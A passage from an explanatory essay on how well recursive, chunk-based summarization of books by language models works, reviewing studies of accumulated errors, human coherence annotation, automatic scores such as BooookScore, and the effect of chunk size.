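- **Abstraction.** Where possible, the summary should describe larger developments and themes instead of listing events. This applied mainly to the higher levels.

Because the labelers made only node-level checks, the "original passage" at a merging step was a set of summaries that a model had written.

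An error carried over from the input summaries therefore counted as correct. Suppose the model writes in a leaf summary that Darcy proposed to Elizabeth, when he only asked her to dance. If it repeats the proposal when it merges the summaries, the result is accurate under the instructions. If it corrects the proposal to a dance, the result no longer matches its input, and a strict labeler should mark it down. The rule could discourage the model from fixing its own errors.

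The training method had a similar limitation because it rewarded each step in isolation. If a leaf summary left out a clue and the final summary made no sense as a result, the model received no penalty for the omission at the leaf.

Labelers could partly make up for this by marking their uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]". A model that learned to do this could have written that Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand "[maybe to dance]", which would have warned whoever handled the next step.

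Labelers who worked on the opening of a book usually did all of its first leaves in one sitting. They had therefore read the preceding text, while the model had only summaries of it, so they could have caught a pronoun that the model had assigned to the wrong person. The researchers later considered this a mistake because it gave people and the model slightly different tasks and complicated their software.

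Wu and colleagues would have preferred to have labelers at the higher levels judge each summary against the full stretch of the book it represented, using the lower summaries as an aid and looking up the original text when needed. They thought this might have reduced the buildup of errors, especially if the model could also answer questions about the book. They started with a simpler task because their models had short context windows, and because the preferred task would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder.

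Their preferred version would work best for errors that look wrong. The researchers mention contradictory or confusing inputs, which would give a labeler a reason to open the book. But a summary in which Darcy proposes at a ball may look sensible, and a contract summary that omits the end date gives no sign that anything is missing. To catch such errors, labelers would need to check the original routinely or at random.

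The simpler version was attractive because of how long each step took. For a leaf, labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read the text, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 of these small tasks, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

The saving came from labeling only a sample of steps to train a model. But checking one book summary from bottom to top means reading every leaf, and 200 leaves at 2.5 minutes each take more than eight hours, compared with about 12 hours to read a whole book in the usual way. Several people could share the work, but together they would still have to read the entire book, and none of them would know the whole story.

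A person can save more time by checking only doubtful statements. OpenAI lists this as an advantage of the method, since a reader can trace an event in the final summary down through the tree to the original text. Omissions are harder to find because the final summary contains nothing to trace. The reader has to start with the leaf summaries and look for what is missing from the higher ones. For *Romeo and Juliet*, that means reading 5,809 words of leaf summaries, almost a quarter of the length of the play, and it still doesn't reveal anything missing from the leaf summaries.

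### What readers of the whole books found

To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. These books were not in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book in full and wrote separate summaries. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7.

The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better. If ties were rare, guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so the labelers' rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Even people who have read the whole book disagree fairly often about the quality of a summary.

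Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Another 15% or so received a 5, and the rest scored lower. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human-written ones.

Whole-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than the summaries from any individual step. We would expect this if the node-level check missed errors, but it doesn't show that the cuts caused them. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Even with perfectly placed cuts, a model that handled 90% of the important points correctly at each step would have only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, correct after a leaf summary and three levels of merging.

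The training results suggest that such model errors contributed. Further training on leaf summaries generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up. The cutting rule hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from a model that made better use of the same kind of input.

Another problem was that the model learned to merge summaries from earlier versions of itself, but in use it had to merge its own, which had changed as it improved. The researchers expected this mismatch to be worse higher in the tree and later in the book, but they didn't measure it.

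Accumulated errors also made the labelers less reliable. Wu and colleagues report, without giving figures, that labelers agreed with each other less when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent. Node-level checking may therefore work worst near the top of the tree, where the input has already been through several rounds of imperfect summarization. Labelers can at least notice that an incoherent summary has a problem. A fluent false statement might do more harm, because they could all agree that the next summary repeated it accurately.

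GPT-3's context window was too short for a comparison with summaries of the uncut books. Later models made such comparisons practical. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization* reported windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude 3 and one million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A book with 200 leaves of 600 tokens is about 120,000 tokens long, so it would fit in either window.

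The labelers also reported the faults they noticed, which Wu and colleagues list roughly in order of frequency and severity. Cuts could contribute to most of these faults, but all of them could also occur in an uncut text. The table lists them in the same order, with possible causes both from cuts and from other sources.

| Fault | How cutting could contribute | How it could happen without cutting |
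|---|---|---|
| Confused characters, with actions and relationships assigned to the wrong people | A leaf begins after the name that a pronoun refers to | The model loses track of the speakers in a long dialogue |
| Minor details in place of the main story | The model cannot tell what will matter later | The model judges importance badly |
| Events listed one by one, without the larger development | The development extends over many leaves | The model repeats events instead of interpreting them |
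| Too much attention to the early part of the book | No obvious way | Early rounds of training used only the openings of books |
| Mishandled flashbacks and changes of scene | The words that signal the change fall in the previous leaf | The author signals the change only faintly |
| Quotations that misrepresent a character | The reason for the character's behavior is in another leaf | The model takes a disguise or a lie at face value |

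The researchers suspected that joining summaries together made the confusion between characters worse. They also mentioned incorrect pronouns and long dialogues as possible causes. The joins come from the summary tree, the long dialogues come from the book, and the incorrect pronouns could come from either. Without tracing individual errors, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

One of the published samples shows how serious such confusion can be. Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* is about Finn Miller, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. Her best friend Maureen, known as Mo, survives and investigates what happened. In one of the model's summaries, Mo dies in the crash and later turns up at a wedding, and Finn's name doesn't appear. The labelers gave this summary an average of 1.5 for accuracy and 2 overall.

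A reader could notice the contradiction from the summary alone, but would need the novel to learn that the dead girl is Finn. If the leaf summaries already contained the mistake, a merged summary that repeated both halves of the contradiction would have been accurate under the labelers' instructions. Wu and colleagues do not trace where this error began, so it could have come from a cut or from a misreading within one leaf.

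The model's summaries of the six nonfiction books were rated much higher than its summaries of the novels. By average rating, the six books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40. Nonfiction may suit the method because each part of a book often makes its own point, so less depends on distant passages. It may also be easier to read, with less dialogue and fewer characters to confuse. Wu and colleagues do not regard six books as strong evidence.

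OpenAI next worked on helping people find faults within a text they could already check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In a tree of summaries, though, a critic that sees only the summaries being merged has the same limitation as the labelers. It could point out that Mo dies and then attends a wedding, but it would need the novel to find out who had died.

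## What readers of the book summaries noticed and missed

The labelers who found these faults had read the novels, but most people who use a summary have not. Neither has a checker whom the method is supposed to save 12 hours of reading. To study what such readers can find, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, showed people summaries from OpenAI's system without the books and asked them to mark every place where the story stopped making sense.

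### How the study worked

Goyal and colleagues hired 11 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had three of them read each of 150 summaries. Of these, 110 were of books and 40 were of film scripts. The larger of OpenAI's two models wrote half of the book summaries, and the smaller, which had 6 billion parameters, wrote the other half. Each worker first practiced on two summaries and received feedback based on annotations by three experts, who were the researchers. The experts annotated ten book summaries in all.

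The readers read each summary in segments of two to four sentences, judging each segment against everything before it. They highlighted any faulty words and chose a type of error. In total they highlighted about 9,600 spans, including language mistakes such as bad grammar and repetition. Each reader averaged about 20 highlights per summary, or one for every two sentences.

The book texts that Goyal and colleagues used averaged about 35 sentences and consisted of summaries from one level below the system's final summaries, joined end to end. Wu and colleagues had built texts this way for tests on BookSum, a collection of books with human-written summaries, because their final summaries were too short to compare. An average book's text consists of two or three summaries, so it has only one or two joins between separately written pieces. Goyal and colleagues counted about 30 coherence errors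 per text, so those joins can probably explain only a small part of them.

The film summaries had no such joins. They came from *Summ^N* (2021), which also summarizes recursively but writes its final text in a last stage that doesn't cut its input. Readers still found mostly the same kinds of errors as in the book summaries. This comparison can't rule out a benefit from the uncut stage, because the film summarizer used a much weaker model. It had also been trained on television episodes, whose viewers already know the regular characters, so it may have learned to leave out introductions.

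### Four gaps in a story

Goyal and colleagues defined four types of coherence error. One is the unintroduced character, a new person who appears without background or a stated relation to the others. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "Mr. Lorry explains" where Miss Manette's father is, and a reader who doesn't know the novel cannot tell who Mr. Lorry is. This can happen when one chunk ends after Lorry's introduction and the next contains the conversation but identifies him only by name.

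The context that OpenAI's system supplied could also cause this. Wu and colleagues asked for each summary to flow on from the ones before it, so there was good reason not to introduce Lorry again in a later leaf summary. If the merging step then dropped the one sentence that introduced him, the merged summary would mention him without saying who he was. But a model that had read the whole novel at once might also leave Lorry's job out of its 35 sentences.

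A missing reference is an event or object that a summary first mentions as though the reader already knew about it. *Fenwick's Career*, a novel by Mrs. Humphry Ward, follows a painter who borrows money from a Mr. Morrison. In the summary, the painter later writes to Mrs. Morrison about "her husband's suicide", which the summary hasn't mentioned before. If the death and the letter fell in different chunks, the first leaf summary might have omitted the death to make room for the painter's own affairs. A model given both passages could also have omitted the death, but its input would have shown that the letter depends on it.

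An abrupt scene change is a sudden shift to other people or another place, or a scene that breaks off when more seems to be coming. In one summary, Miss Manette is about to leave for France to find her father when the scene moves to a courtroom, where a Mr. Darnay is charged with treason. The reader never learns whether she found her father. Cutting a book into chunks can encourage such jumps, even though each summary had to flow on from the earlier ones, because a model that knows the previous scene only from a summary may not be able to tell how the next one connects to it.

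In this case, though, the jump is also in the novel. The human-written summary that Goyal and colleagues print beside the model's begins the trial with "Five years later, in 1780" and describes Darnay as a young Frenchman. Cutting the novel where Dickens divided it would still put the two scenes in different chunks. The reader needs a few words of transition, which better placement of the cuts would not supply.

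The last type is inconsistency, where one part of a summary contradicts another. The Fenwick summary probably contains one, since the painter moves to London to pursue his career and soon afterwards impresses a patron "in Paris". If one leaf summary had put him in the wrong city, a merging step that copied both statements would have preserved the conflict. A model can also contradict itself when it writes a long summary in a single pass.

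Many of these error types also appear in models newer than GPT-3. Chang and colleagues later built their own list for those models, deliberately without relying on this one, and found considerable overlap.

### Agreement about passages and about whole summaries

Before designing the detailed task, Goyal and colleagues tried the usual method of asking for one score. Three workers rated the overall coherence of 100 generated book summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

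α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement they observed and D_e is the disagreement they would expect if the same scores were assigned at random. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The workers' alpha was 0.19, so they disagreed 81% as much as random scoring would have. For news summaries of about three sentences, an earlier study with a similar setup had reached 0.48.

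Agreement was much higher on short passages. When the question was only whether a segment contained any coherence error, the workers' alpha was 0.69 and the experts' was 0.90. Part of the gain may come from asking a yes-or-no question, and part from the workers' training. Still, the result supports splitting up a checker's task, as long as the checker can see what came before each piece.

Two people who agree that a segment has a fault may have different faults in mind. The table, from Goyal and colleagues, shows agreement on the exact words marked for each type of error, with the experts' figure in brackets. It also shows the recall and precision of a single worker and of a program trained to find the errors.

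| Type of error | Agreement (alpha) | Worker's recall | Worker's precision | Program's recall | Program's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintroduced character | 0.69 (0.91) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt scene change | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Missing reference | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Inconsistency | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

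### What a recall of 0.17 means

The researchers had no answer key, so they compared each worker with two others who had read the same summary. They counted an error as real if either of the two had marked it. A recall of 0.17 means a worker also marked 17% of the missing references that at least one of the other two had marked.

Inattention could explain the figure. Suppose all the missing references in a summary are equally easy to notice, and each reader independently notices 17% of them. Three readers together would notice 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, so more than half would go unnoticed.

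But the readers may instead have had different standards. Each might have found everything they considered unexplained, and the three lists might still have had little in common. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd* says that Bathsheba dismisses a bailiff and decides to run "the farm" herself, without having mentioned that she has one. Only one worker marked this. Someone else could reasonably infer that she owns a farm and read on.

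The experts' results support the second explanation. The three experts had written the definitions themselves, yet their alpha on missing references was only 0.25, or 0.39 when the researchers counted overlapping marks as the same mark. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such low agreement, so it would be wrong to conclude that readers overlook 83% of missing references.

Precision could be this low even if every mark were correct. If each reader noticed 17% of the errors, two other readers would together confirm only 1 − 0.83², or 31%, of any one person's marks, which matches the precision in the table. Goyal and colleagues read the marks and judged that even those made by only one worker usually identified real errors, so they pooled all three workers' marks.

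Unintroduced characters are easier to agree on because the reader only has to check whether a new name comes with a few words about who it is. Contradictions should also be fairly objective, which makes the recall of 0.16 more troubling than the similar figure for missing references. To spot a contradiction, a reader has to remember an earlier statement, perhaps from 20 sentences before. Some of the disagreement may still be about what counts as a contradiction, since a painter who moves to London can later visit Paris. Even the experts' alpha for inconsistencies was only 0.18.

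### Jumps that barely affect the score

Goyal and colleagues also checked which types of error went with low overall coherence scores. For each type, they correlated the number of errors a worker marked in a summary with the score that worker gave it. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in perfect step with the number of errors, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

Missing references had the strongest correlation with scores, at −0.29, followed by grammar mistakes at −0.25, unclear pronouns at −0.24 and unintroduced characters at −0.22. The correlation was −0.09 for inconsistencies and only −0.05 for abrupt scene changes. Squaring that last figure gives the share of the variation in scores associated with the number of scene changes, a quarter of 1%. Yet Goyal and colleagues regard scene changes as one of the main differences between the models' summaries and human-written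 ones.

Readers may accept jumps as normal in a summary. Nearly every summary may also have had many jumps, so their number did little to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Noisy overall ratings can't be the whole explanation, because other errors correlated with the same ratings four to six times as strongly.

If OpenAI's labelers cared as little about jumps between scenes as these readers did, training did little to discourage the summarizer from making such jumps. The labelers' instructions included a convention of starting a new line for a change of scene, but a summary could follow it and still leave the reader lost.

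As groups, language mistakes had a correlation of −0.34 with the overall score and coherence errors had one of −0.26. Language mistakes also distracted readers, who tended not to mark a missing reference if the same words contained a grammar mistake. Chang and colleagues found that newer models make few such mistakes, so readers of current summaries might notice more of the gaps, or they might equally give high scores to prose that reads smoothly.

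Researchers still commonly ask for a single coherence score. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has people rate six summaries of the same document, with instructions that coherence "concerns surface readability and linguistic quality". The lowest score covers unclear references, but a summary that jumps fluently from one scene to another could easily avoid that score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) has language models score news summaries from 1 to 5, and reserves a 3 for those with gaps in logic or abrupt transitions "at one or two points". That scale suits a summary of a few sentences. A book summary with ten abrupt transitions and one with three might both get a 2, and the score wouldn't show where the transitions are.

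Automatic scores did worse. ROUGE, the most widely used, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When Goyal and colleagues shuffled all the sentences in each of the larger model's book summaries, the version of ROUGE that counts single words stayed at 41.9 because it ignores word order. When they repeated half the sentences, the score rose to 44.7. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, scored both the original and shuffled summaries 0.51.

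### A program that marks the gaps

The program in the table was T5-Large, a small language model that Goyal and colleagues trained on about 4,200 of the annotated sentences. For each sentence, it used the preceding part of the summary to predict whether the sentence contained an error, what type it was, and which words contained it. Like the human readers, it had no access to the book.

The program had higher recall than a single worker on three of the four types, including 0.49 against 0.36 for scene changes. Its precision was lower on all four, so it also raised more false alarms. Both differences are expected, because the program was trained on the combined marks of three people, who together mark more than any one of them. The comparison understates the program's precision because it counts only two people's marks as real. When the researchers counted all three people's marks, the program's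 precision for scene changes rose from 0.35 to 0.58.

The program found almost no inconsistencies, with a recall of 0.02. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples in its training data.

They also trained programs on artificial errors, two of which resemble the damage a cut might do. To imitate a lost introduction, they deleted the sentence in a human-written summary that first mentioned a person or thing. To imitate a jump between scenes, they replaced the next sentence with a later one from the same summary. They set every program so that about 70% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, then measured how many of the faulty sentences it caught. The program trained on lost introductions caught 61% of the sentences with unintroduced characters, compared with 90% for the one trained on readers' marks. For scene changes, the program trained on artificial jumps caught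 35%, compared with 82% for the one trained on readers' marks. Gaps made by removing or swapping sentences are evidently a poor match for the ones readers notice, so a study that injected such gaps into summaries could misjudge how well a checker would do on real gaps.

More recent models also find some types of error better than others. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) asked four language models to find errors in summaries of dialogues. GPT-5 did well at finding parts of the conversation missing from the summary, and somewhat less well at finding words credited to the wrong speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at finding misattributed words and events in the wrong order, but moderate to poor on most other errors. The weakest of the four was close to guessing on most types. The models could compare each summary with the dialogue, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with the summary alone.

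### Errors that leave no trace

Someone who reads only the summary can notice a gap if the summary still contains something that depends on the missing part. For example, a reader can tell from the letter of sympathy that a death is missing. The summary of the cycling contract that lost the end date doesn't mention anything lapsing, so a reader using these four types would have nothing to mark.

False statements can read just as smoothly. In the summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Darnay goes free "after his patriot friend, Roger Cly, testifies against him". In the novel, the patriot is John Barsad, and Roger Cly is a different witness, whom Dickens describes as Darnay's servant. In the comments that Goyal and colleagues print with this passage, readers ask who Darnay is and what happened to Miss Manette, but none questions Cly. A careful reader might wonder why Darnay goes free after a friend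 testifies against him, but couldn't tell from the summary that the model had merged two witnesses.

The Fenwick summary has the opposite mistake. The painter has lunch with "Madam de Pastourelles, a beautiful artist, and Eugenie, a wealthy benefactor". According to The Spectator's *Fenwick's Career* (1906), a review of the novel, the heroine is Eugenie de Pastourelles, so the summary appears to have split one woman into two. A chunk boundary could have caused this if one chunk used her first name and another her title, because the merging step would have had no sign that both names referred to the same person. A model could also make the mistake within a single passage that used both. Either way, the summary describes two separate women, so a reader without the novel has little reason to suspect an error.

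Most false statements in newer summaries may be of this inconspicuous kind. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classified the errors that six language models made in summarizing book-length texts. In 95% of the unfaithful cases, the model had added something plausible that the source did not support. In the other 5%, it misrepresented what the source did contain, mostly by confusing people, things, or the relations between them. An invented detail need not clash with anything else in the summary, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

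Training a summarizer to avoid the gaps that readers notice therefore carries a risk. If a summary mentions Mr. Lorry without introducing him, a model could fix the gap by looking up who he is or by falsely calling him Miss Manette's uncle. Either fix would satisfy a reader who has only the summary, and that reader couldn't tell that the second was false. Goyal and colleagues suggest using their program to correct summaries after they are written. To avoid adding false details, a correction step would need access to the book, or at least to the leaf summaries. Even with the source, people can miss errors. *STORYSUMM*, by Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, found that people who had the original short stories could agree that a summary was accurate when it wasn't.

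### No uncut summaries for comparison

All 150 summaries came from systems that cut the text, so the study cannot show how many of the errors came from cutting. Goyal and colleagues were cataloging errors, not looking for their causes. They also did not record where the cuts fell in each book, and separating placement effects from partition effects would require that information.

The researchers gave another GPT-3 model the opening sentences of three summaries and asked it to continue each story in about 500 words. The stories contained almost no unintroduced characters, missing references or abrupt scene changes. Their main fault was repetition. A model of that generation could evidently keep track of characters and scenes when it made up the story itself, so the gaps in the summaries probably came from condensing a long source. But the summarizers had to condense and work from chunks at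 the same time, and we can't tell from three invented stories which of the two caused the gaps.

The human-written summaries partly control for the effect of condensing. A person also had to fit *A Tale of Two Cities* into a short text and still said who Darnay was and that five years had passed, so condensing doesn't make such gaps unavoidable. But that writer presumably knew the whole novel and was also a better writer than GPT-3, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chunk boundaries either.

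A direct test would have one model summarize the same book both in chunks and as a whole, then have readers mark the same four errors in each summary. Current models can process a whole novel at once, but no published study appears to have repeated the annotation with them.

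## Chunk size and the number of cuts

Two groups of researchers came close to running that test by varying chunk size. Larger chunks mean fewer boundaries, so cuts separate fewer neighboring sentences, and more related passages that are far apart fall in the same chunk. If cutting causes many of the errors in a summary, summaries should improve as chunks grow.

### Confusing passages in summaries of new books

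Chang and colleagues collected 100 books published within the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens each. They avoided classics because models' training data included both the books and published summaries of them. GPT-4 summarized every book twice from chunks of 4,096 tokens, once by hierarchical merging and once with a running summary. Four proofreaders then read the summaries without the books, highlighted whatever confused them, and wrote questions about it.

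The proofreaders marked 1,193 errors, 353 in the merged summaries and 840 in the running summaries. The running summaries had more errors partly because they had more sentences, but their error rate was also higher, at about 22 per 100 sentences compared with about 13 in the merged summaries. The table gives an example of each type of error and its rate per 100 sentences.

| Type of error | Example | Running | Merged |
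|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A "mysterious man" appears, and the reader never learns who he is | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | A mission sets out to find a woman, and the outcome is missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A man questions a colleague about an investigation, with no hint of why she would know about it | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The story switches abruptly to another character's point of view | 2.2 | 1.6 |
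| Duplication | The cost of a school roof comes up twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A chase on a pier seems to have no bearing on the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | A man appears to marry his own mother | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | A woman is heartbroken by a man's decision "despite" loving him | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Causal omission and salience had no equivalent among the errors that Goyal and colleagues defined for older models. A cut could cause any of the first four types, for instance by separating a character's action from the reason for it, but these errors could also occur because the summarizer had to leave something out.

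Each summary took a proofreader about 30 minutes, so Chang and colleagues automated the marking. GPT-4 received the whole summary and one sentence from it, and decided whether that sentence contained any of the eight errors. The resulting measure, BooookScore, is

100 × (sentences with no marked error) / (all sentences in the summary),

averaged over the 100 books. A summary of 40 sentences with errors in four of them scores 90, even if one of the four has several errors.

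### Ninety-two cuts or two

Chang and colleagues tested chunk size by giving Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, the same books in chunks of 2,048 and of 88,000 tokens. A book of average length splits into 93 chunks at the smaller size and three at the larger.

| Chunk size | Cuts in an average book | Score, merged | Score, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 92 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| 88,000 tokens | 2 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

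The average score of the merged summaries fell by only 0.8 points, while that of the running summaries rose by 12.3. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the scores of one set of GPT-4 summaries, the average had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Claude 2's averages vary about as much, chance could easily explain the drop but not the rise.

The larger chunks kept far more of each book's internal links intact. Among the longer links between mentions of a character that Bourgois and Poibeau measured, one spanning 1,950 tokens would be cut about 95% of the time with the smaller chunks and 2% with the larger ones. One spanning 12,300 tokens would always be cut with the smaller chunks, and about 14% of the time with the larger ones. Yet the merged summaries became no more coherent. Perhaps most of the gaps readers notice come from condensing a long book, which both versions had to do.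 Or the larger chunks may have prevented some gaps while Claude 2 made new mistakes on the longer inputs. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

For running summaries, the gain probably had little to do with broken links. Both methods start from the same kind of chunks, so the 12.5-point gap between them at 2,048 tokens must come from what the model does after the cuts. Chang and colleagues blame the complexity of updating, since the model has to decide what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganize. They also found that models kept adding material and rarely removed any, so a separate compression step was needed.

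Larger chunks reduce the number of updates in an average book from 92 to two. If each update preserved 99% of the facts from the opening chapter, about 40% would survive 92 updates and 98% would survive two. *ConCise* (2026) makes the general argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its origin. Rewriting a summary therefore cannot recover a fact the previous version lost. The fact can return only if the text mentions it again, as Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) note in *MaxIM*, a study of the running summaries that AI agents use as memory.

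Halving the number of updates may not be enough to improve running summaries. GPT-4's scored 82.5 with chunks of 2,048 tokens and 82.4 with chunks of 4,096, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers also allowed longer summaries with the larger chunks.

Chang and colleagues also compared running summaries with summaries of uncut text, using science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words. GPT-4's score on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that compares word sequences, was 13.2 with chunks of 256 tokens, 13.7 with chunks of 512, and 14.9 when it read each story whole. For the one story they describe in detail, the running summary was more disjointed and spent space on an illegal drug and on weapons. This suggests that avoiding repeated updates helps with short texts too, but the differences are small and ROUGE measures coherence poorly.

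In 100 comparisons of GPT-4's summaries, readers preferred the running summary for detail 83 times and the merged one 11 times, even though merging was the more coherent method. Overall, they preferred the merged summary 54 times and the running one 44 times.

### Coherent summaries that omit or misstate the story

GPT-4 grades each summary without access to the book, so the score measures coherence, not faithfulness. The merged summary that dropped the cycling contract's end date would score 100.

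With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2's summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the entire story of the first generation and concentrated on the end of the book. Claude 2 also named the wrong woman as a character's mother. Neither mistake would necessarily confuse someone who hasn't read the novel, so the score may not reflect them. Larger chunks could therefore have made the summaries much more or much less faithful while the score stayed near 91.

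Chang and colleagues left that question to a follow-up study, FABLES. More recently, *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of a novel. Finding the errors requires comparing chapters.

No one measured how many coherence errors GPT-4 overlooks. Chang and colleagues showed proofreaders errors that GPT-4 or other people had marked, and the proofreaders at least partly agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's marks and 79.7% of the human ones. These figures measure precision. Measuring recall would have required a complete list of the errors in each summary, but only one person marked each summary.

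A score of 91 could be too high if GPT-4 has low recall. The score means that GPT-4 marked nine out of 100 sentences, of which about seven really are faulty. If it finds only half of the faulty sentences, there are 14, and the true score is 86. Scores for different chunk sizes can still be compared only if GPT-4 misses a similar share of faulty sentences at each size. That share may differ, because Claude 2 wrote a different kind of summary when the chunks were longer.

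### Where a chunked system loses its score

A flat score like that of Claude 2's merged summaries can hide a gain and a loss that cancel out. Xu and colleagues designed their product of three factors to separate such effects. It compares four scores for the same task:

- **S₀** is the score of the correct answer.
- **S₁** is the score with perfect outputs from every chunk and the best possible merger.
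- **S₂** is the score with the same perfect outputs and the actual merger.
- **S₃** is the score with the actual outputs and the actual merger.

The system retains a share S₃/S₀ of the ideal score. Multiplying and dividing by S₁ and S₂ leaves this unchanged:

S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂) = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

Suppose the four scores are 1, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.684. Then ρ_task is 0.80, ρ_agg is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, and ρ_model is 0.684/0.76 = 0.90. Their product is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684. Perfect chunk summaries would raise the score only to 0.76, and adding a perfect merger would raise it to 0.80.

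That ceiling also applies to node-level checks. A person who caught every mistake in the chunk summaries and in merging them would remove the losses in ρ_model and ρ_agg. The final summary would still fall short by 0.20, because even perfect chunk summaries would lack information it needed.

With real books, nobody has perfect chunk summaries or a perfect merger to use in the calculation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the factors directly, so they infer which one dominates from how the score changes with chunk size.

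### When cutting should beat a single pass

Larger chunks should raise ρ_task, because fewer passages are separated from the text they depend on, but they may lower ρ_model, because models make more mistakes on longer inputs. Xu and colleagues offer a proposition about when cutting a text works better than leaving it whole. They define loss as −ln ρ, which turns the product into a sum. In the example, the losses are 0.22 for the task, 0.05 for the merger and 0.11 for the model, or 0.38 in total.

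The proposition assumes that the loss from a single pass grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and that the loss from cutting is at most a fixed amount per chunk. If both assumptions hold, cutting beats a single pass on every text beyond some length.

For example, let x be the length in units of 10,000 tokens, and suppose the loss is 0.01x² for a single pass and 0.05x for the chunked system, where a system with loss L retains e^(−L) of the ideal score. At 20,000 tokens, the single pass retains 96% of the ideal score and the chunked system 90%. Their scores are equal at 50,000 tokens. At 100,000, the single pass retains 37% and the chunked system 61%. The proposition doesn't give the crossover length for any real model.

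The measurements partly support the assumption about a single pass. When GPT-4o mini had to find the value for one key in a list, its accuracy fell from 0.99 at 32,000 tokens to 0.86 at 64,000 and 0.60 at 128,000. Its loss rose from 0.01 to 0.15 to 0.51, more than doubling each time the length doubled. But the larger GPT-4o made no errors at any of these lengths, so cutting the list into chunks could not have improved its accuracy on this task.

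The decline was gentler for summarization. GPT-4 Turbo's ROUGE score was 0.088 on texts of 4,000 tokens, 0.081 at 64,000 and 0.074 at 128,000. Relative to the shortest texts, the added loss was 0.08 at 64,000 tokens and 0.17 at 128,000, so it roughly doubled when the length doubled.

The assumption also cannot hold indefinitely for every measure. One of the tasks offers four possible answers, so a model that guesses still gets about 25% right, and its loss levels off near −ln 0.25, or 1.39, however long the text becomes. ROUGE has a similar floor, because almost any two English summaries share some words.

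Xu and colleagues' proof assumes that the combined losses from dependence between chunks and from merging grow no faster than the length of the text. That may suit a long list of numbers, but it is doubtful for stories such as mystery novels. If a passage in any chunk may depend on a passage in any other, the number of possible broken links grows much faster than the number of chunks. Three chunks form three pairs, while 93 form 4,278.

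Splitting the text into chunks helped most clearly when the task was to find a number. GPT-4o gave the requested number 33% of the time when it read a list of 128,000 tokens in one pass. GPT-4o mini did so 11% of the time in one pass and 55% of the time with chunks of 4,000 tokens.

### The best chunks were neither the smallest nor the largest

For summarization, Xu and colleagues cut texts of 128,000 tokens into equal chunks, then merged all the chunk summaries in a single final step. The table shows ROUGE scores (higher is better) for three models. Qwen2.5 72B could not read the larger chunks.

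| Chunk size (tokens) | Chunks | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 16,000 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 64,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| Uncut | 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | – |

All three models did best with chunks of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Llama's best chunked summaries scored 0.28, compared with 0.19 for its summaries of the uncut text. The corresponding gain for GPT-4o mini was only 0.02, and its summaries of the uncut text beat those made from two or four chunks, which doesn't obviously follow from the theory.

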